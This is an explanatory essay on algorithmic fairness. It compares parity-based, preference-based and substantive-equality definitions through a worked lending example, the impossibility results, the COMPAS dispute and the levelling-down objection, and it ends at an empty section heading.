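# Should fair machine learning aim at parity, preference-based protection or substantive equality?

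## What does it mean for a prediction about a person to be fair?

Fair machine learning, also called algorithmic fairness, is the study of how to keep predictive models from wronging the people they affect. Banks, employers, universities and courts use these models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, admission or pretrial release. Most of the field's methods come from computer science, but its arguments draw on moral philosophy and discrimination law, where disputes about equal treatment are much older.

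Researchers broadly agree that a model should not discriminate by race or sex, but they disagree about what that requires. Some aim at parity, where the model treats groups alike or gives them favourable decisions at equal rates. Others favour preference-based protection, which allows unequal rates if no group would want to exchange its arrangement for another. Advocates of substantive equality think both aims are too modest because they leave in place the disadvantage that made the groups look different.

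### From a record to a decision

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* describes classification as guessing an unknown outcome from things one can observe. For example, a lender cannot yet observe whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at observable facts, called features, such as income, debts and credit history. The lender also has records of old loans, each marked with its outcome, called the target label. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that connect features to labels. It produces a classifier, a rule that takes a new applicant's features and returns a guess about whether the applicant will repay or default.

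Most classifiers reach the guess in two steps. The model first computes a score for the applicant, ideally the share of people with the same features who repay. The lender then approves everyone whose score clears a threshold. The threshold reflects the lender's interests, so the best one depends on what each kind of mistake costs the lender. If rejecting a good borrower costs as much as approving a bad one, the best threshold is 50%. *Classification* gives a credit example in which a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending then pays only when the chance of repayment is above six in seven, or about 86%. So a lender may rationally refuse people who, by its own estimate, will probably repay.

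The label needs as much scrutiny as the score. Someone has to decide what counts as "default", because loans go bad by different amounts and over different periods. In the credit data that the chapter analyses, the US Federal Reserve recorded whether a person had been at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account. Another lender could define default differently and train a different model. The records are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, note that collecting this information without sampling bias would take a randomised trial. The lender would have to lend to some people at random, including people it expects to default.

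A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law commonly forbids discrimination. Not every trait qualifies. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, Barocas and colleagues discuss an employer who rejects left-handed applicants. One such employer is merely arbitrary, but if left-handed people were denied jobs, housing and schooling wherever they turned, left-handedness would start to look like race or sex. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts, here repayment. Groups often differ on such measures. In the Federal Reserve's data on 174,047 people with both a credit score and an outcome, the distribution of scores varies strongly by race.

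### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, where the groups differ in some sensitive attribute. Suppose also that we know which applicants would repay, although no real lender could know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved and would default | 16 | 8 |
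| Refused and would have repaid | 12 | 6 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 24 | 62 |
| Approval rate | 64% | 32% |

(A quarter of the approved loans fail, so the business makes sense only if a default costs less than three times what a repaid loan earns. Assume that it does.)

An applicant from group A is twice as likely to get a loan as an applicant from group B. The lender has a decent argument that this is fair, because applicants from A are also twice as likely to repay (60% compared with 30%). The lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group, so a good borrower has the same chance of getting a loan in either. Of the people it approves, 75% repay in each group, so an approval is equally reliable for both.

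A critic could also point out that, in the same table, the lender approves 16 of the 40 people in A who would default (40%), but only 8 of the 70 in B (about 11%). Whether this counts as a privilege for A depends on whether a loan that someone cannot repay is a benefit, which the table doesn't show.

### What might be wrong with 64% and 32%

One possible fault is that the model predicts poorly from B's records. Wachter and colleagues use the term technical bias for a model's failure to predict outcomes equally accurately across protected groups. They contrast it with social bias, where the data reflect an unequal society quite accurately. Their example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to assign A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted grades to each school's past results, so it capped the grades of strong students at schools with weak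 records. The authorities soon replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' predictions. This dealt with the technical bias but, as Wachter and colleagues stress, did not address why some schools had weak records.

The lender's gap comes mainly from the base rates, since 60 people in A would repay and only 30 in B would. Technical bias against B does not explain it, because the model classifies 86 of B's applicants correctly and 72 of A's, and it identifies good borrowers equally often in both groups. The question is then why fewer people in B would repay.

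In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas and colleagues reason that if differences in ability and ambition cancel out across whole groups, a large gap in base rates suggests a cause beyond the individuals. They imagine a case where people default mostly because they unexpectedly lose their jobs, and one group holds less secure jobs. Better data would not help much, because nobody can foresee the layoffs when the loan is made. The model could be as accurate as the facts allow and still reduce that group's access to credit because its jobs are less secure.

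But much depends on the assumption about ability and ambition, which is less safe for applicants than for whole populations because people choose whether to apply and lenders influence that choice. A lender that advertised mainly to struggling households in B would see a low base rate among B's applicants, however well the group as a whole was doing. It is harder to spot a lender that discourages people from applying. If the lender discouraged half of B, and the remaining 50 were a fair cross-section, every percentage given above would stay the same, yet most people would call that lender unfair. Approval rates alone also cannot distinguish a lender who marks B down out of spite from one whose applicants reflect an inequality that arose elsewhere.

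How much of an inherited inequality is the lender's business? Here the chapter distinguishes several readings of equality of opportunity, the moral ideal that arbitrary barriers should not decide who gets desirable positions:

- On a narrow reading, decision makers owe similar treatment to people who are similar now, in the respects that matter for the decision. A lender who judges everyone by the same well-founded estimate of risk has done its part.
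- On a broad reading, the ideal concerns schools and other basic institutions, which should give people of equal ability and ambition similar prospects long before they ask for a loan. The cost falls on taxpayers.
- A middle reading asks the lender itself to discount differences that stem from past injustice, and to bear some of the cost.

The middle reading is attractive for university admissions, where a low test score may reflect the school more than the student. It fits lending less well. Barocas and colleagues concede that, taken to its logical conclusion, it could require a bank to approve a large loan to someone who cannot repay it.

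### Two questions for sorting the definitions

Computer scientists have mostly defined fairness in ways that a program can check. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2018) surveys these definitions and sorts them by whether they require statistical parity or are based on what groups would prefer, and by whether they concern treatment (the decision process) or impact (the results).

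| | Parity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | Unawareness; counterfactual measures | Preferred treatment |
| **Impact** | Group fairness; individual fairness; equal opportunity metric | Preferred impact |

Unawareness means the model does not use the sensitive attribute. Counterfactual measures require that a prediction would have been the same if the person's sensitive attribute, and whatever it causes, had been different. Group fairness is demographic parity, which requires groups A and B to have the same approval rate. Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for people who are similar by some agreed measure. The equal opportunity metric, which the survey lists as "equality of opportunity", compares approval rates only among people with the favourable label, such as those who would repay.

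*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the terms in the right-hand column. Group benefit is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 64% for A and 32% for B. Preferred treatment holds when no group would benefit more under another group's decision rule. Preferred impact holds when every group benefits at least as much as it would under a stated parity rule.

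The table is useful, but its categories overlap and it is incomplete. Individual fairness compares people rather than groups, and it could equally be classed under treatment. The columns overlap because Zafar and colleagues designed their preference conditions as relaxations of parity, so a model that meets a parity condition also meets the matching preference condition. The table also omits predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often in every group, although the lender could cite it in its own defence.

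Gajane and Pechenizkiy compared each definition of fairness with a related theory from the social sciences and found that the definitions do not offset disadvantages that people did not choose. The equal opportunity metric, for instance, accepts the label as given and ignores how race or sex may have affected a person's prospects before the label was recorded. In their view, prediction cannot be fair without attention to social conditioning and unequal access to resources.

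This accurately describes most of the table, since none of these measures depends on why B's base rate is 30%, but it is a little too sweeping for demographic parity. A lender bound by that rule must raise B's approval rate or lower A's, whatever the cause of the gap, and Gajane and Pechenizkiy themselves name affirmative action as its biggest implementation. However, demographic parity has no way to distinguish a disadvantage that people chose from one that they did not.

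To fill this gap, Gajane and Pechenizkiy called on researchers to formalise two ideas from political philosophy. One is Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, which accepts unequal shares that result from people's own decisions but not those that result from unequal endowments. The other is Amartya Sen's equality of capability, which would compensate people for their unequal power to turn opportunities into things they can do or be. They acknowledged that equality of capability requires a great deal of information about each person and is hard to express mathematically.

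### Formal equality, substantive equality and a borrowed name

Legal and political theorists describe this disagreement as one between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging people by the same relevant standard when a decision is made. Substantive equality means removing the disadvantage and social hierarchy that shape people's position before and after the decision. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) illustrates the difference with a college that admits students purely on grades and test scores. The college satisfies formal equality if it measures applicants accurately and treats similar ones alike. But if Black and white children attend unequal schools, its admissions also carry that inequality into the college.

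The phrase "equal opportunity" is confusing here because it names both a metric and an ideal. The metric comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). For loans, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. The example lender meets this requirement because it approves 80% of those people in each group. The ideal is much broader, and people who endorse it disagree about which barriers count, as the philosopher Gideon Elford explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*. An admissions committee might only rule out explicit race and sex discrimination, or it might also abolish preferences for the children of alumni, or also take account of the social disadvantages that leave some candidates less qualified. Elford adds that some people understand the ideal as a rule for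 selecting candidates, and others as a condition of society as a whole.

A thought experiment by Bernard Williams, which Elford retells, shows that a model can pass the equal opportunity metric and still fall far short of the ideal of equal opportunity. A society that gives great prestige to its warriors used to recruit them only from rich families, but now lets everyone compete and selects by physical strength. The rich still win every place, because the poor are too badly fed to grow strong. If a few poor applicants were strong enough, and a model predicted strength without error, it would admit every strong applicant from either class. The model would therefore pass the metric, even though most poor children never had a realistic chance.

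A perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies Hardt and colleagues' metric. They consider this a merit, and it is one for someone who wants to reward better prediction. But if the lender had perfect foresight, it would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B. It would make no mistakes and would satisfy the metric at 100% in both groups, yet applicants from A would be twice as likely to get a loan.

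## What does parity between groups require, and why do its versions conflict?

Parity between groups can mean equalising any of several rates in a lender's records. In the definitions below, G is the applicant's group, Y is the target label (1 for someone who would repay, 0 for someone who would default), and Ŷ is the lender's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of applicants in group A whom the lender approves.

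### Definitions for groups

Fairness through unawareness, a form of treatment parity, leaves G out on the idea that race or sex should not count in the decision. But an applicant's other features often reveal G, as a postcode can in a segregated city. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings.

Demographic parity compares approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The moral idea behind statistical parity is that a benefit such as credit should reach each group in proportion to its share of the applicants. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that it can also be checked without knowing who would have repaid, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for that reason.

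However, demographic parity doesn't constrain which members of each group get loans. In their Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) imagine a classifier that judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other wrongly. If half of each group is qualified, the classifier approves half of each and satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues warn that something similar can happen without malice when a lender has little data on one group. They also object that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. In the example from the previous section, only 30 of B's 100 applicants would repay, so if a lender raised B's approval rate to A's 64%, at least 34 of its loans to B would fail.

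The equal opportunity metric looks only at people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This quantity is the true positive rate (TPR). Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default (Y = 0), whose approval rate is the false positive rate (FPR). Both requirements rest on the idea that people who behave alike deserve the same treatment, whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the requirements change a lender's incentives. If its model predicts badly for B, the lender cannot simply turn away more of B's good borrowers, so it has to find better data or bear the cost of its mistakes itself.

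Predictive parity reverses the condition and starts from the lender's decision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. Calibration extends the idea of equal PPV from approvals to every score, so that among people with the same score, the same share must repay in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which a score of 70% must also mean that 70% of the people who receive it repay. They argue that without calibration, a decision maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently based on their group.

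The lender's results are as follows.

| Measure | Rate that must match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Equal opportunity metric | TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.114 |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 0.75 | 0.75 |

So the lender fails demographic parity and equalized odds. It would also fail calibration if we counted approval and refusal as two scores, because only its approvals are equally reliable in both groups. A third of the people it refuses in A would have repaid (12 of 36), compared with about 9% in B (6 of 68).

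### Definitions for individuals

Since these measures compare averages, a lender can satisfy all of them and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness as a remedy. Their classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for any two people x and y it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

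where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D measures how different their chances are. With one natural choice of D, two applicants who are 0.05 apart on d may differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of approval. A sharp cutoff breaks this rule, because it gives 100% to the applicant just above the line and 0% to the one just below. The lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually and let a lottery settle the cases in between.

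The main weakness of individual fairness is that somebody has to choose d, the measure of how alike two individuals are. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation choose it, and they want the choice to be public. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their proposal. Procaccia and de Raaij mention the idea of learning d from random people's judgments of how alike two individuals seem, though this would also copy those people's prejudices.

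Deciding which applicants are similar is a moral problem as well as a practical one. Suppose two applicants have the same debts, but one earns less because employers have discriminated against her. Are they similar? Dwork and colleagues note that some colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, and they allow the measure of similarity to be adjusted in this way. So a defender of formal equality and a defender of substantive equality could both accept the inequality above and still disagree about almost every applicant.

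Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that, for an applicant from B with features x,

P(Ŷ = 1 with G set to A | x, B) = P(Ŷ = 1 with G set to B | x, B)

and likewise for applicants from A. Checking this takes a causal model, which is a set of equations for what affects what. The analyst first uses the applicant's features to infer background facts that nobody observed, then changes G in the equations, and finally recalculates everything that G affects, including the features and the decision.

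Kusner and colleagues give a car insurance example that also shows how unawareness can backfire. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the model fixes the problem, because the model can then separate a preference for red cars from aggressive driving.

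The definition depends on the causal model, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying one is a strong assumption. It also depends on whether changing someone's race means changing only the entry on a form, or also the neighbourhood, school and family wealth that race may have influenced. Kusner and colleagues' definition covers everything downstream of the attribute, and they add that if race is protected, the mother's race should be too. It is then hard to say in what sense the hypothetical applicant is still the same person. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers criteria that do not rely on this kind of intervention. It tests them on the law school admissions data Kusner and colleagues used, and finds that the two approaches can lead to different choices of model.

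### Why the lender cannot match every rate

The lender's false positive rates differ by a factor of 3.5 although its true positive rates and predictive values match exactly. This follows from the base rates. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The lender approves TPR × p × N people who would repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N people who would default. The PPV fixes the ratio of bad loans to good ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV, so a PPV of 75% means one bad loan for every three good ones. Setting the ratio of the two counts equal to this and rearranging gives the formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the conflict:

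FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.40 for group A and 0.43 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.114 for group B. Only the first factor differs. If the base rates stay at 60% and 30%, the lender can equalise the false positive rates only by letting the predictive values or the true positive rates differ between the groups.

To raise B's false positive rate to 40% while still approving 24 good borrowers, the lender would have to approve 28 people who would default. B's predictive value would fall from 75% to 46%, so most of the lender's loans in B would fail. The lender could instead become stricter with A, but with the same model it would then also refuse good borrowers in A without helping anyone in B, which is a case of levelling down.

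Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration, the same average score in each group for people who would repay, and the same average score in each group for people who would default. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, where x is the average score of people who would repay and y is the average score of people who would default. If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of p, here 0.6 and 0.3. That is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, so the model must give everyone who would repay a score of 100% and everyone who would default a score of zero.

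There are therefore two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. If base rates are equal, a lender can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, although such a score is of little use. (For yes-or-no decisions, the formula leaves slightly more room. A lender that never approves anyone who would default has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups whatever the base rates, even if it wrongly refuses half of the good borrowers in each.) Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

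Neither proof depends on how anyone arrives at the prediction, so a human loan officer faces the same conflict as a model.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about American courts. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by Northpointe. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, and judges consult it when they decide whom to release before trial. The score is based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race, so in that narrow sense COMPAS satisfies unawareness.

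In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters matched COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, to public criminal records and checked whether each person was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. Unlike in the lending example, a positive prediction here counts against the person. A false positive is someone whom COMPAS rated as higher risk but who did not reoffend.

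| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk, and reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it had more often rated white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and appealed to predictive parity, the last row. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. Each side could accept the other's arithmetic because they were measuring different things.

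Chouldechova's formula connects the rows. With base rates of 51% and 39% and similar predictive values, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable. One can get a rough sense of how much the base rates matter by putting the white base rate into the formula for Black defendants and leaving the other terms alone. Their false positive rate then falls from 45% to 27%, close to the 23% for white defendants. (This is only an exercise, since a different base rate would normally change the other terms too.)

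Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained with a cutoff of 7. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its sample, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake substantially affects the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

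The formula shows that Northpointe could not have equalised everything in COMPAS, but it does not show that Northpointe equalised the right thing. Chouldechova considers a simple policy with two penalties, the harsher one for people with high scores. The average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is then the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating meant 30 extra days in jail, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would spend about six more days there, on average, than white defendants.

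The base rates themselves are also open to question. ProPublica's label recorded new arrests, not crimes. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data. Lending has a similar problem. Records that count only loans from formal banks understate how reliably people repay in immigrant communities that lend informally. Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all take the label as given, so none of them would detect this. (Wachter and colleagues make this dependence the basis of their test for bias-preserving metrics.)

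### Do unequal error rates show that a model is unfair?

Philosophers have asked whether the conflict matters at all, since some of these measures may have nothing to do with fairness, and a model that fails such a measure is not unfair for that reason. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that calibration and equal false positive rates present a fairness trade-off only if both capture something important, and he rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

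An example from Procaccia and de Raaij shows why one might doubt that fairness requires equal error rates. A bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to everyone whose chance is at least 75%. In one group these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the other from 50% to 100%. Among applicants who would repay, the bank turns away about 56% in the first group and 42% in the second, even though it holds everyone to the same standard. The rates differ because they average over everyone in a group, including people far from the cutoff, and the two groups have different mixes of clear and borderline cases. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

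Hedden (2021) generalises this doubt in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines that everyone randomly receives a coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Hedden considers this perfectly fair, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examines, the predictor violates ten,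 including demographic parity, and satisfies only calibration. He concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

Hedden accepts the objection that rooms are nothing like races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in a room does not affect how a coin lands. He answers that a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. He is right, but a critic of COMPAS can still say that unequal error rates are unfair when group membership has shaped people's features or labels. The coin case does not address this narrower claim, because Hedden removed any such influence. He also considers people whose features do come from an unfair society, but he again assigns them to the rooms at random.

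*People are not coins* (2022) gives a different reply, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The two cases do differ, because the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a lender estimates an applicant's risk from the records of similar people. An applicant who would have repaid can complain that the lender refused them because of what those other people did. If such refusals fall more heavily on one group's good borrowers, the complaint is at least partly about the group.

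The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), as summarised by Hedden, defends the relevance of error rates in another way. A decision maker has to weigh false positives against false negatives, and it seems unfair to weigh them differently for different groups. For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. These ratios seem to show a preference for mistaken detention over mistaken release for Black defendants, and the reverse for white defendants. But COMPAS applied the same cutoff to everyone, and the bank example shows that a single cutoff can produce different error ratios even when the decision maker weighs the errors the same way for each group.

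Hellman, however, treats an unequal ratio only as potential evidence of unfairness, and Hedden accepts that failing one of the ten criteria he rejects could also be evidence. They therefore disagree largely about how strong the evidence is. Hedden says this depends on the base rates and on the mix of clear and borderline cases in each group. In the lending example, TPR and PPV match across the groups, so we would expect the base rates to produce the gap in false positive rates. We can therefore learn little about the model from that gap alone.

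Calibration is not enough for fairness, as Hedden recognises. A lender that gave everyone in A a score of 60% and everyone in B a score of 30% would be calibrated. With a cutoff of 50%, it would approve all of A and none of B, including the 30 people in B who would repay. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so examples on either side do not generalise. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) goes further and denies that calibration gives scores the same meaning across groups or has any special advantage over the other measures. Its subtitle refers to the reference class problem, which is that one person belongs to many groups with different rates. A score could be calibrated for men and women and for older and younger applicants, yet overstate the risk of lending to young women.

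A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari helps to explain why supporters of equalized odds and supporters of calibration disagree. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm depending on morally arbitrary traits. For a loan, the justifying feature could be whether the applicant would actually repay, which leads towards equalized odds, or the evidence of risk that the lender has when it decides, which leads towards calibration. The second reading seems fairer to the lender, who cannot act on facts it does not have. A refused applicant who would have repaid is likely to take a view closer to the first.

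### When can the measures be reconciled?

Recent work has clarified when the other pairs of measures fit together. Bargh and colleagues (2026) examined demographic parity and equalized odds. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the difference between their approval rates is

(p for A − p for B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, in which case it does no better than random selection. Their mortgage example has 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. A bank that preselects 30% of the applicants satisfies both measures if it picks 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, but then the applicants it picks are no more likely to repay than the rest. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing the base rates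 before enforcing demographic parity.

Another approach is to satisfy different measures at different stages. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of Kleinberg's co-authors, describes an algorithm that supplies calibrated scores and a person who applies a threshold to them. The decisions can have equal error rates if the person only applies the threshold. The survey also covers classifiers that refer some cases to a human. If the remaining cases have equal base rates in both groups, the classifier can meet every condition on those cases. In the lending example, this could mean referring 50 of the 70 people in B who would default, if the lender could somehow identify them. Someone would still have to decide those 50 cases, and the formula applies to all the lender's decisions, including those.

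Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by adjusting a finished model. Their method gives up unawareness because it uses a separate threshold for each group, and it sometimes chooses between thresholds at random. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls randomising a classifier's predictions "intuitively disturbing". It treats calibration as clearly desirable and equal error rates as contested, partly because of infra-marginality. Procaccia and de Raaij observe that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions over the past decade without settling on one, leaving practitioners unsure what to do.

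Green responds to the conflict by looking beyond the individual decision to the institutions around it, while Kusner and colleagues change what the lender predicts. They argue that if race affects whether people default, the lender should predict the part of the outcome that race did not cause, rather than default as recorded. The groups have equal base rates on that target by construction, so the equal opportunity metric and predictive parity no longer conflict, as long as the causal model is right. But if B's applicants default more often because they hold less secure jobs, a lender that scored them as though their jobs were secure would still lose money when layoffs came, and the borrowers would still have defaults on their records.

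## Does parity help the groups it is meant to protect?

Suppose a regulator orders the lender to satisfy demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate for groups A and B. The lender could cut A's approvals from 64 to 32 or raise B's from 32 to 64.

| | Cut A to 32 | Raise B to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | At least 16 more refused | At most 6 more approved |
| Applicants who would default | At most 16 more refused | At least 26 more approved |
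| Effect on the other group | None | None |

If the lender drops 32 of A's 64 borrowers, at least 16 of those dropped would have repaid, because only 16 of the 64 would default. In B, the lender currently refuses only 6 people who would repay, so at least 26 of the 32 extra loans would default.

Both options satisfy the regulator, but they cost the lender different amounts. Suppose a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns. If the lender halves A's loans at random, it gives up 24 good loans and avoids 8 bad ones, for a net loss equal to the earnings on 8 repaid loans. Raising B's approvals would cost it the earnings on at least 46. If it had to choose one option, it would save money by cutting A's loans, which does nothing for B. In practice it would probably do some of each, because the first few changes in either group involve borderline applicants and cost little.

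### The charge of levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field does this routinely. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can move some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those about whom the model is least sure. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by moving some white patients to "low risk". More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient is better off.

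Nobody would choose this outcome deliberately. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute it to the way developers select models. Parity constrains only the difference between groups, so a lender satisfies demographic parity whether it approves everybody or nobody. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that is equal enough. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about it, and both groups contain some of these decisions. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore often to raise one group's rate a little and lower the other's.

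To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset about adults' incomes. They enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the gap closed partly because the better-off group did worse (men in the first two cases, women in the third). A code sample from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, gave similar results. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. A developer could easily miss this, because fairness reports tend to include only the size of the gap.

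The toolkit results are milder than the cancer example because the worse-off groups gained something. The results count as levelling down only if the better-off group's loss was unnecessary, and Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that these results alone don't show whether it was. The computer vision results are more troubling because every group lost.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the underlying attitude "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake and gives no weight to how well off people are. Few researchers in the field have argued for that view, but those who measure only the gap between groups act as though they held it.

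### Is equality worth anything if nobody gains?

The levelling-down objection is much older than machine learning. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the philosophers Christiano and Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If nobody goes, all three drown and so end up equal. A strict egalitarian seems committed to preferring this to an outcome with two survivors. The objection rests on the idea that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

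Most egalitarians answer that they care about welfare as well as equality. They can say that equality among the drowned counts for something, but that two lives count for far more. This avoids the absurd verdict, although someone who accepts the idea behind the objection will still deny that equality among the drowned counts for anything. The answer is also a weak defence of halving A's loans, because it lets us say that the policy is good in one respect but leaves B's applicants no better off.

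Equality can also matter because of what unequal treatment expresses. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss two cases of levelling down with very different meanings. When the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all instead. The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it did not treat Black residents as equals. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage. Gay and lesbian couples still could not marry there, yet they understood the measure as support for their cause. So levelling down can help a disadvantaged group indirectly. It is harder to see how levelling down by a model would help in this way, since few applicants learn that a bank has moved a threshold.

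Scarcity provides a better defence. A university with a fixed number of places cannot admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another. The same would be true if our lender had money for only 96 loans, the number it makes now. Giving each group 48 would move 16 loans from A to B, which would not be levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses of this kind. They object to losses of goods such as an accurate diagnosis, which one patient can have without taking it from another. But medical goods can also be scarce, as in their example of a health authority that can afford to screen only a fixed share of the population, where screening one person means not screening another.

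### Floors instead of equal rates

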